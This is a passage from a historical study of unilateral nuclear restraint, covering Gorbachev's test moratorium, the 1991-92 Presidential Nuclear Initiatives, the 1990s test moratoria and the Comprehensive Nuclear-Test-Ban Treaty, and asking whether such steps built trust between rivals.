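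The policy was also hard to change. Kraemer wrote that disputes over testing had been among the administration's most heated internal fights about arms control, and he urged special care in reopening them. Shultz and Matlock did look for a way to respond. The letter Matlock prepared in August 1985 proposed that each leader name a representative for confidential talks. A covering memorandum to Reagan said that the talks might break the stalemate over verification, and that if Gorbachev refused them, the American public position would be stronger. Matlock wanted the letter ready in case private soundings suggested Reagan should send it. American officials could thus use the same letter for a serious purpose and for propaganda, though they tended to treat Gorbachev's interest in publicity as evidence that he was not serious.

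### Whether Gorbachev was sincere

By August 1986 the American government had evidence that the pause was causing Gorbachev some trouble at home. The evidence was in a confidential analysis by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American agency that monitored foreign media. The analysis is now in the *USSR* folder of Matlock's papers at the Reagan Library. In May the commentator Alexander Bovin had told Soviet television viewers that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". In June General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff had said on Hungarian radio that a country which stopped testing fell behind while its rival kept learning. Gorbachev twice went on television to reassure citizens who had written to him about the danger. The day after he announced the August extension, the party leadership summoned senior media and propaganda officials to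 a meeting, apparently to help build domestic support for the decision.

Soviet spokesmen had a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice when they spoke to foreigners. That explains Chervov's interview better than it explains Bovin's remark or Gorbachev's efforts to calm his own public, since a government trying only to impress the West would gain little from acknowledging its own citizens' worries about the moratorium. The analysts thought Gorbachev might face pressure to resume testing. According to one theory, this kind of domestic political risk should make officials believe a rival's reassurances. Yet the analysts concluded that he had designed the speech mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in the United States and Western Europe.

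That month Matlock, in *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, called the moratorium a "centerpiece of the Soviet propaganda offensive". He accepted that Gorbachev had taken a risk by proposing it, but thought Gorbachev was continuing it because it was beginning to win support in Congress and among American allies.

Matlock's argument shows how a long pause can fail to persuade. Suppose an American analyst saw a 20% chance that Gorbachev was sincere, and kept that estimate when Gorbachev announced the pause, because an insincere leader would have announced it too. Gorbachev then renewed it four times. If a sincere leader had a 90% chance of renewing it each time and an insincere one only 60%, the analyst's confidence should have risen to about 56% by early 1987. But if the pause was impressing Western publics and splitting the United States from its allies, an insincere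 leader would also have wanted to continue it, so the renewals gave officials like Matlock less reason to believe he was sincere. If an insincere leader was just as likely to renew it as a sincere one, the analyst should have stayed at 20%.

Soviet sources on the moratorium's origins are less extensive than American sources on the response, but they show that people around Gorbachev wanted a new approach. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in March 1985 that arms control needed "revolutionary approaches", and Gorbachev told *Time* that September that he wanted to break a "vicious circle".

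The Soviet record on the abolition plan, which included a test ban, is more detailed and shows mixed motives. Senior military and foreign ministry officials drafted the plan. According to Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer Andrei Grachev, they expected the United States to reject it and hoped to score propaganda points, but thought that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev thought Reagan might really agree. By adopting the plan, he also trapped the officials into supporting deep cuts they had not expected to make. In April 1986 he complained to visiting members of Congress that Americans called his proposals propaganda but would not test his intentions by accepting them.

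Grachev was close to Gorbachev and had reason to present him favourably. But Gorbachev later accepted deep arms cuts and intrusive inspections, and announced another test moratorium in 1991, which supports Grachev's account. Gorbachev most likely did want to end nuclear testing, and also expected to benefit by embarrassing Reagan and slowing SDI. A Soviet leader who feared an American shield would have wanted to slow SDI for defensive reasons, so trying to slow it did not prove hostile intent.

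Gorbachev's decision to go public was weak evidence of insincerity. An insincere leader would have done it for show, but a sincere one who expected Reagan to refuse could put pressure on him almost only through Congress, allies and voters. By treating publicity as a sign of bad faith, American officials ruled out one of the few methods a sincere but weaker party could use.

### The slower effects

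In July 1986, the Soviet Union began to let outsiders check its test moratorium. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) calls this a dramatic demonstration of Soviet openness to verification inside the country. Instruments near a test site can detect smaller explosions than instruments farther away can, so the stations were an early case of demonstrative verification.

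Matlock mentioned the stations in his August note only to say that Gorbachev's speech contained nothing new on verification. He was unimpressed partly because American officials wanted to know how large Soviet explosions were, which the stations could not measure while no tests were taking place. The project did show that Moscow would accept American scientists and equipment near a very sensitive site, which Khrushchev had refused to do on any useful scale.

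The moratorium also gave Reagan's opponents in Congress an argument. In mid-December 1985, 46 senators, including 12 Republicans, urged him to resume talks on a test ban. A House resolution also called for negotiations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* opposed it and claimed that Gorbachev's announcement had encouraged the arms control lobby even though Moscow had finished its tests for the year. The House passed the resolution in February 1986. In August it voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest tests. That measure did not become law, so Congress had put political pressure on Reagan but had not yet forced him to stop testing.

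American and Soviet experts on testing met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations, which would proceed in stages. At a summit that December they agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Experts visited the sites in January 1988. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was due in September at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk.

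American officials favoured measuring a bomb's yield with instruments buried within a few metres of it. Engineers can calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave spreads through the surrounding rock. A distant seismic station records only a much weaker tremor, whose strength depends partly on local geology. The close-in method is more intrusive, because foreigners have to bring their equipment close to another country's weapon. It also requires an explosion, so the Soviet Union could not have hosted its half of the experiment during the moratorium.

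In 1990 the two countries ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, and both entered into force that December. Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with reviving the subject of test limits and so preparing the way for the experiment and the ratifications. This is plausible, but the agreements resembled what Washington had wanted before 1985. In a 1982 directive, Reagan called for better verification before the United States ratified the two treaties. A second directive, in February 1983, suggested joint trials of measuring techniques. At the United Nations in 1984, Reagan proposed exchanges of experts, but the Soviet Union refused.

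The main change after 1985 was therefore that Moscow began to accept American proposals. Gorbachev's new policy may have produced both the moratorium and this cooperation, so the moratorium did not necessarily cause the cooperation. The treaties that came into force also allowed each country to continue tests of up to 150 kilotons, although Gorbachev had asked for an end to all tests.

### Whether persistence wore down distrust

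The strongest claims for the moratorium's influence come from two scholarly works. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman wrote that it promoted a peaceful image of the Soviet Union among the American public, American allies and "a few Reagan administration officials". Alan Collins went further in "GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War" (1998), arguing that Soviet willingness to persist despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". GRIT is Osgood's strategy of graduated concessions.

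American records partly support the claim about public and allied opinion. Matlock, who had no reason to flatter Gorbachev, wrote in August 1986 that the pause was making inroads in world opinion. The records give less support to the claim about officials. In August 1985 Matlock helped to draft a letter that described the announcement as more suited to propaganda than to negotiation, and he wrote about the pause in nearly the same terms a year later. He was only one official, but he was influential, knew the Soviet Union well and favoured talking to Gorbachev. Reagan and Shultz came to take Gorbachev seriously, but their reaction to the abolition plan shows that they had begun to do so by January 1986, when the pause was only five months old.

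Relations had also started to improve before the moratorium. Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister in September 1984, and new arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985. Public pressure had begun even earlier. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on interviews with Reagan-era officials to argue that they listened to critics of the arms race. Von Hippel likewise credits the protests in Western Europe and the American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, along with both leaders. These movements had influenced Reagan before Gorbachev came to power, so the moratorium added to existing pressure.

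Later Soviet actions gave American officials much better evidence. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the two countries agreed to eliminate their medium-range ground-launched missiles, and they eventually destroyed about 2,700. The Soviet Union accepted strict verification and a proposal that Reagan had first made in 1981. It also completed its withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989. These steps were harder to reverse than a pause in testing. A government can resume testing within months, but it cannot quickly rebuild a class of missiles it has destroyed under foreign inspection.

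In a note of August 1986, Matlock listed what the Soviet Union should do if it meant what it said: accept American proposals on verification, ratify the two test treaties, start reducing its nuclear weapons and stop fighting in Afghanistan. Gorbachev's government did all of these things within about four years. A fall in American distrust after 1987 is therefore easy to explain without the moratorium, because Moscow had met conditions that a senior American adviser had set in advance.

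The expert talks are the only direct American response that historians can trace to the moratorium with much confidence, and even those began after Gorbachev had added an offer of inspection. Collins could reply that the moratorium also made the later steps easier by improving the atmosphere and keeping negotiators talking. It may have, and he claims only that it began to reduce suspicion.

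## The American and Soviet nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy or withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union followed. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moratorium on nuclear testing had not stopped American tests, responded eight days later and in some respects went further than Bush. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a second round in January 1992. These steps are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

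### What the two leaders announced

Most of the cuts concerned tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms such as artillery shells and mines that armies and navies would use in battle. Strategic weapons are the long-range ones with which each country could strike the other's homeland. Bidgood and Revill list both packages, which matched closely:

| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
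|---|---|---|
| Tactical, on land | Destroy all ground-launched weapons | Destroy artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Tactical, at sea | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Do the same, and destroy all of them if the United States would too |
| Strategic bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
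| Land-based strategic missiles | Take off alert those due for retirement | Take 503 off alert |
| New programmes | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for aircraft | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev also promised to cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which he and Bush had signed in July. He said he would shrink the army by 700,000 troops and stop nuclear tests for a year. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date.

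Bush's speech combined unilateral steps with proposals that required a Soviet partner. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, a short history by Susan Koch, an official who worked on the initiatives, identifies these as the proposals for talks and for one formal agreement. The agreement would have eliminated all land-based missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Moscow matched the rest of the package without accepting this part.

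### What the United States gave up

The idea of giving up nearly all tactical nuclear weapons came from Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (National Security Archive, 2016), a collection of declassified documents, reports that Scowcroft thought it would solve several existing problems for Washington. Germans objected to short-range weapons that would have exploded on German soil. South Korea wanted fewer American nuclear weapons on its territory while it dealt with North Korea. Japan and New Zealand disliked visits from ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons.

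The military case for the weapons had weakened too. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance the weapons were meant to stop, had dissolved in July, and the Gulf War had shown how much the United States could do with precise conventional weapons. The Navy was already interested in taking nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and the Senate had voted to end several of the programmes that Bush cancelled. The federal deficit was about $200 billion, and Bush asked his advisers whether they could save money while showing that the world had changed.

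Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney objected because he and his staff thought tactical weapons abroad reassured allies and helped protect them. But in a 2012 case study that Bidgood and Revill cite, Koch wrote that officials could not say no because Bush clearly meant to go ahead.

A suspicious Soviet analyst could therefore have concluded that the United States was giving up fairly little. The naval cuts even favoured the United States. Some American officials had argued since at least 1989 that tactical nuclear weapons only helped the weaker Soviet navy to match the American one. Destroying the ground-launched warheads was at least difficult to reverse, but the naval cuts were easier to undo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders that the United States would keep the ability to use the naval weapons it placed in storage, and asked the services to plan for returning them to sea.

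### Why the reply came so quickly

Gorbachev had decided to respond favourably before Bush gave the speech. On the morning of 27 September, Moscow time, an American diplomat briefed him and delivered a letter from Bush. Gorbachev had consulted his defence and foreign ministries by the time Bush telephoned. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) records that he gave a positive answer "in principle" and compared the initiative to the Reykjavik summit, where he and Reagan had come close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. He offered to praise the initiative on the Soviet evening news that day, but Bush explained that the speech would not begin until three in the morning in Moscow.

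Bidgood and Revill suggest that Bush's personal approach may have helped. The call let Gorbachev ask what the package covered and whether Bush expected him to act, and the two men agreed on what Bush would tell Americans about the likely Soviet response. But Bush gave Moscow less than a day's notice. Gorbachev had given similarly short notice in 1985, and American officials took it as a sign of propaganda. If Soviet leaders interpreted much the same procedure differently in 1991, the difference must be explained mostly by what Bush was offering and who was receiving it.

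Gorbachev had been asking for many of these cuts for years. He proposed eliminating short-range nuclear weapons in 1987. He raised naval arms control with the American secretary of state in 1988 and with Bush at Malta in 1989, but the Americans had refused to discuss naval weapons. Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew went to Moscow in October 1991 to explain the initiative, and told officials from four Soviet republics that the United States "had conceded in naval arms control what the USSR has long sought".

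#### The fear of losing control

In August 1991 hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it interrupted civilian control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and hastened the country's break-up. Bush wanted to act while Gorbachev was still in office to respond. The National Security Archive's account of that autumn (2016) reports that tactical weapons were in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics, which American officials did not know. When the Soviet Union ended, 3,429 strategic warheads were outside Russia, according to a separate Archive collection, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

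Bidgood and Revill think it unclear whether the same fear moved Moscow, but the American intelligence services had little doubt. A November 1991 assessment, excerpted in the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, attributed the speed and content of Gorbachev's reply to the high priority Soviet officials gave nuclear security. Destroying artillery shells and short-range missile warheads would remove most of the tactical weapons in the non-Russian republics. The National Security Archive, working from Soviet records, likewise finds that the generals saw the value of withdrawing such weapons from republics close to independence, especially Ukraine. Soviet commanders who feared that Ukraine might inherit nuclear shells had reason to withdraw them even if they thought Bush was lying.

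Gorbachev also needed to look like a leader. His aide Andrei Grachev later wrote that the initiative let him act again as the head of a nuclear superpower after the coup had reduced his government to a temporary one. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary entry for 6 October (translated by the National Security Archive) that the staff had rushed Gorbachev onto television before Bartholomew's talks began so that he would not seem to be acting at American bidding.

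#### Money and modernization

The Soviet economy was in crisis, and arms cuts offered a way to save money. In a memorandum translated by the National Security Archive, the defence industry official Vitaly Katayev estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 12,150 million roubles and cost 1,117 million to carry out, for a net saving of 11,033 million. Bidgood and Revill put the net saving at about $263 million at the time and call it a significant share of the military budget. But Katayev's total includes the cut of 700,000 troops, so the nuclear measures alone would have saved less. Officials may well have expected savings when they drafted the reply, but they cannot have relied on Katayev's estimate, which he drew up about a week and a half after Gorbachev's speech.

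The Soviets also passed up an obvious saving by keeping their nuclear bombers. Chernyaev's diary describes the bombers as 3% of Soviet strategic forces and calls the Tu-160s "flying coffins". The drafting group had nearly agreed to scrap them when the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, an airman himself, objected.

Bidgood and Revill say that by 1991, unlike in 1985, both countries had largely finished modernizing their forces, but they are unsure how much this mattered. The Soviet programme was less finished than they suggest. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991) reported that successors to two land-based missiles were still in development and that Gorbachev had placed no limits on new submarine missiles. Bartholomew complained in Moscow that nobody would tell him which missile programmes would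 continue.

### Whether the initiative persuaded anyone

Gorbachev needed little persuading that Bush meant no harm. Over the previous year, their governments had signed START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Suppose Gorbachev was 80% confident that Bush was benign before the announcement, and thought that a benign American president would announce such cuts 90% of the time and a hostile one 60% of the time. The announcement should have raised his confidence only to about 86%. A general who started at 20% would have reached about 27% and still thought deception much more likely.

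Chernyaev's diary for 27 September describes a discussion with military and foreign ministry officials, including the chief of the General Staff, Vladimir Lobov, as Gorbachev prepared for Bush's call. Chernyaev mocked the military's suspicion that Bush wanted to "deceive and humiliate us", and eventually persuaded the generals otherwise. Gorbachev then kept them in the room while he spoke to Bush.

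The diary is unusually good evidence because Chernyaev wrote it at the time and took part in the discussions. In *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, 1991*, Savranskaya and Melyakova (2011) describe him as a leading architect of Gorbachev's foreign policy. He also had little patience with the generals' way of thinking, and he may have made their doubts sound cruder than they were. The generals' agreement doesn't prove that their opinion of Bush had changed, either. They may have agreed because the cuts suited them or because their president had made up his mind.

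The Soviet reaction to the proposed ban on land-based missiles with several warheads suggests that the suspicion survived. The Soviet Union kept a large share of its strategic warheads on such missiles, while the United States had put most of its multiple-warhead missiles on submarines, which the ban would not affect. Soviet negotiators told Bartholomew that the ban would leave the United States with twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. American delegates reported a uniformly strong negative reaction, including comments that the United States was seeking a strategic advantage. The complaint was reasonable given the warhead counts, so it does not show that Soviet officials distrusted everything Bush had done, but whatever goodwill he had earned was not enough for them to accept giving up a large share of their strategic warheads.

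The Defense Intelligence Agency observed that several of the proposals Moscow accepted quickly, such as taking bombers and older missiles off alert, would have minimal effect on its strategic forces. But the reply as a whole was very large. Gorbachev went 1,000 warheads below the START limit and, by the CIA's estimate, promised to destroy or store almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads. Moscow would have had strong motives to reciprocate even if the initiative had changed no one's view of American intentions, and the records contain no clear example of an official whose view it changed.

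Bush's announcement changed the American position on naval weapons. Washington had refused for years to discuss them, and Soviet leaders could not safely give theirs up alone. After the announcement, Gorbachev could tell his generals that the United States was giving up the same kinds of weapons. This kind of reassurance depends much more on the cuts being real and roughly equal than on faith in the other government's motives.

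### Cuts without a treaty

Neither leader arranged for inspectors to check what the other had promised. Soviet negotiators raised the subject first, asking on 6 October about sharing information on how each country would destroy its warheads. The Americans replied that the steps were unilateral. Later that month a paper by the American defence and energy departments ruled out exchanging anything beyond non-sensitive information about safe storage and transport. The United States had demanded verification in 1985, but it now preferred to avoid outside scrutiny of its own warheads.

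Gorbachev gave Bush a timetable on 29 October. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991) preserves the text. The Soviet Union would withdraw its tactical weapons from the fleet within eight or nine months. It would finish destroying naval weapons by 1995, air-defence warheads by 1996, mines by 1998, and artillery shells and tactical missile warheads by 2000. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December. Yeltsin reaffirmed the promises for Russia in January 1992 and expanded them somewhat, but Russia still had no legal obligation to keep them.

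NTI notes that outsiders cannot easily establish whether either country has complied or intends to keep complying. In 2004 an American assistant secretary of state, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, and the Russian foreign ministry objected that they were goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2018 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments that Russia was violating. Satellites can observe a storage site but cannot count the warheads inside it, so without agreed inspections Russia had no accepted way to disprove a false charge.

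A treaty might have come too late. START had taken nearly a decade to negotiate and allowed seven years for its cuts, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush spoke. Waiting for inspectors could have left thousands of tactical weapons in newly independent states. That winter, Congress approved money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. American experts later gained some practical contact with the work through this aid, but that did not substitute for a count of the warheads.

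The initiatives contributed to one formal agreement, START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993. It banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It also limited warheads on submarines, which partly addressed the Soviet complaint of 1991, but the treaty never took effect. Neither country has accepted a legally binding limit on the tactical weapons that made up most of the 1991 cuts.

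## The test moratoria of the 1990s and the test ban treaty

In October 1991, as part of his answer to Bush, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The United States had kept testing throughout his first moratorium, but this time other governments followed. By August 1996 all five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had stopped testing. That September they signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The treaty has never entered into force, but none of the five has openly tested since.

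### Moscow's pause and the American Congress

The Soviet Union gave up little with the new halt. In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, leaked radioactive material, and public anger forced the government to close the site, according to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019). *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the number of Soviet tests there at 456, which was nearly two-thirds of the country's total. The Soviet Union moved testing to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where international protests helped limit it to one more explosion, on 24 October 1990. Gorbachev was so extending a pause that had already lasted almost a year. Boris Yeltsin renewed the halt for Russia and asked the United States to reciprocate. France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

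Von Hippel describes the American legislation of 1992 as a response to Yeltsin's appeal. In June the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt, which would lapse if any former Soviet republic tested. In August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a longer plan, according to the League of Conservation Voters' record of the vote, *Nuclear Testing Ban*. President Bush disliked the plan, but it was part of a bill that also funded energy and water projects, and he signed the bill on 2 October.

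Russian restraint gave American legislators an argument for stopping tests, but many had wanted to stop long before, as the House vote of 1986 showed. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that the end of the Cold War reduced the need for improved warheads. Members also did not have to trust Moscow, because foreign instruments could detect a sizeable Russian explosion, and the condition in the House version would then free the United States to test again.

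### What the American law required

The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment banned all American nuclear tests until July 1993. After that, the government could carry out up to 15 tests, including up to three with Britain, to fix specific safety or reliability problems. The president had to certify that any reliability test was vital to national security.

The federal code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, required all underground testing to end after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The exception applies to a test by any foreign state, but only after the deadline. Summaries often get this slightly wrong. Von Hippel writes that the ban depended on other countries having stopped by the deadline, and the League of Conservation Voters mentions only tests by the former Soviet republics.

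On a plain reading of the law, India's test in May 1998 lifted the ban after about nineteen months and left every president since then legally free, under this law, to resume underground tests. A law usually binds leaders more firmly than a speech does, but any foreign country could end this ban by testing. Only the first nine months were fully unilateral, because the ban after 1996 depended on what other countries did.

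### Why Clinton did not resume testing

When Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, he had until July to decide whether to use the 15 permitted tests. The weapons laboratories wanted all 15, with six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had no background in nuclear weapons and declined to sign until she had heard more. She called a meeting of laboratory officials and outside experts. Von Hippel attended, so his account is first-hand, but he had written a memorandum against testing and was recalling the discussion 26 years later.

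The technical case for the tests was weak. The law allowed safety tests only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature available was a chemical explosive for submarine missile warheads that was less likely to go off in an accident. The Navy had refused it because it could make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range. The laboratories also did not appear to have specific worries about the reliability of any weapon.

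Two of the other outsiders made political arguments for testing. The physicist Sidney Drell thought the government needed the laboratory directors' support to get a test ban treaty through the Senate, and could win it by letting them test. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, wanted Britain to be able to test. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of a third laboratory, Sandia, then suggested that the laboratories could accept a halt if the government paid them as much for not testing as it had for testing.

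O'Leary recommended no tests. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all disagreed, but Clinton sided with her. On 3 July he announced that the arsenal was safe and reliable. He said more tests would have some benefits, but they would undercut American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and would ensure that other nations resumed testing.

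In von Hippel's account, Clinton was predicting how other governments would react to American tests, which he could do without deciding whether their restraint was sincere. Nobody in the account argued that the United States should stop testing because Russia had shown good faith. Large Democratic majorities in Congress also favoured a test ban, and weapons experts had failed to show that Clinton needed the tests.

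Britain's pause required even less trust because Britain had no test site of its own and relied on Nevada. Engineers there had drilled a hole 1,600 feet deep for a British warhead and hung the instruments in a tower above it, but when Clinton stopped American tests, Britain had to stop as well.

### Maintaining warheads without explosions

The bargain with the laboratories became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains American warheads without nuclear explosions. In subcritical experiments, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, either by using too little plutonium or by the way they compress it. At Livermore, scientists fire 192 lasers at tiny pellets of fusion fuel to study some of the physics of a nuclear explosion. Others simulate whole warheads on supercomputers and check the simulations against the experiments.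 Engineers have also made the first stage of warheads less likely to fail by injecting more of the hydrogen gas that boosts the explosion.

All this was expensive. Soon after Clinton's decision, an official on his National Security Council staff was enforcing a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme. By 2017 Congress was providing $9.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Adjusted for inflation, the old minimum would have been about $6 billion. Some of the money pays for refurbishing old warheads, and von Hippel blames part of the growth on poor management. The United States was spending more than it had during the Cold War, although it had about 80% fewer operational weapons.

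The programme helped the pause last by giving the laboratories a stake in a world without tests and by securing the future of Livermore, which some officials had thought redundant. It also weakened the military argument for resuming tests. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical need for explosive tests.

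But the more easily the United States could do without tests, the less its restraint revealed about its intentions. It had carried out 1,030 tests by 1992, while China has carried out only 45 in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. An American government that wanted to keep its lead over China would have had good reason to stop, especially if China then stopped too. Spending billions on stewardship did not make the signal more convincing, because a hostile United States would also have paid to keep its warheads working.

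The American pause may have looked like a bigger sacrifice in 1993 than it does now. The American weapons laboratories argued at the time that their warheads were too finely designed to last without testing, while cruder Russian ones would fare better. If they had been right, a joint halt would have favoured Russia. By 2008 most of the American weapons establishment had concluded that the existing designs would stay reliable. A Russian analyst who believed the laboratories would have had some reason to take the pause seriously in 1993, but less reason with each year that the United States successfully maintained its warheads without testing.

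### The last tests before the deadline

In September 1993, American satellites detected preparations for a Chinese test. Clinton had warned in July that if another nation broke the moratorium, he would order preparations to resume testing and ask Congress to approve. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, wrote a memorandum urging the government not to carry out this threat. He argued that if the United States tested, Russia would too, and so would Britain if Washington let it.

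American restraint did not persuade China to stop testing at once. After China tested on 5 October, Clinton did not test in return, and he extended the American pause in 1994 and 1995. China went on to carry out eight tests by 29 July 1996, more than a sixth of all the tests in its history.

Clinton also had to consider the other members of the NPT, most of which had renounced nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), a promise to complete a test ban by 1996 was part of the package that led them to extend it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons could demand a test ban whatever they thought of American or Russian motives. Von Hippel had warned in his 1993 memorandum that a new round of tests would undercut the effort to extend the NPT.

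The approaching ban gave governments that still wanted test data a reason to hurry, as the coming pause had in 1958. In 1995 France ended its three-year pause and began a final series of six tests, which it finished early the next year. Von Hippel attributes the series to France's recognition that testing would soon end. China declared its own moratorium only after its July 1996 test, when negotiators had almost finished the treaty. Its private reasons are unknown, but the timing suggests that it wanted to complete its programme before the ban and gave little weight to the American example.

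Negotiators had been working on the treaty since 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can adopt a text only by consensus. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended without consensus in August 1996, mainly because India objected. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Clinton and 65 other leaders signed it on 24 September, six days before the final deadline in the American law.

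The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The negotiators understood this to cover any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, so subcritical experiments remain legal. A network of more than 300 monitoring stations already operates, but member states cannot order on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. For the treaty to enter into force, 44 named countries must ratify it, and nine of these have not ratified or have withdrawn their ratification.

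The moratoria made the treaty easier to conclude, since China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states still testing when talks began in 1994. But the Russian pause followed protest and the loss of the main test site, and the American one came from Congress and a technical review. The NPT deadline also put pressure on negotiators to finish. There is only very weak evidence that any government stopped testing because it had come to believe in another's good intentions.

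### How restraint lasted without a treaty in force

India and Pakistan each carried out several tests in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium. Neither has tested since, although neither has signed the treaty. They had just obtained the data they wanted, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. In an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, Rabia Akhtar draws on the two countries' experience to argue that unilateral steps can be useful even when they do not lead to agreements, because they gain time and make a tense rivalry more predictable. A pause of more than 28 years without a treaty fits that argument.

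In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority and got less than half the votes. Of the 54 Republicans, 50 voted against it. Some opponents doubted that stewardship would work. Others, led by Senator Jon Kyl, thought the United States would obey the treaty while other countries cheated, even though Russia had by then gone nine years without an acknowledged test. Tactics also contributed to the defeat, since Kyl had secretly collected promises to vote no and the Republican leadership gave supporters little time to respond.

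Both countries continued their pauses anyway, which shows that the pauses depended little on the treaty. Since 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested. It carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017 and announced a moratorium in 2018. The monitoring network detected all six. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been fewer than 12 tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945.

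Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but the United States did not follow. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, which his officials justified as restoring parity with the United States. They also said that Russia would not test unless the United States did. The American promise in the 1992 law was similarly conditional, because another country's test could end it.

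### Accusations and threats since 2019

Large explosions are hard to hide, so recent disputes concern very small ones. In 2019 the head of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the treaty's ban on all nuclear yield. Russia's foreign minister called this "a crude provocation" (Kimball 2019, *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*). Schneider complains that journalists ignore State Department findings that Russia, and possibly China, has conducted nuclear tests (2025, *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*).

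On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, shortly after Putin announced tests of two new nuclear-powered delivery systems. It was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. His energy secretary said within days that the order did not cover explosions, but Putin told his military to prepare options for resuming tests.

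In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior US State Department official for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden the explosion by decoupling. Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor that reaches distant instruments. Another American official said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test site.

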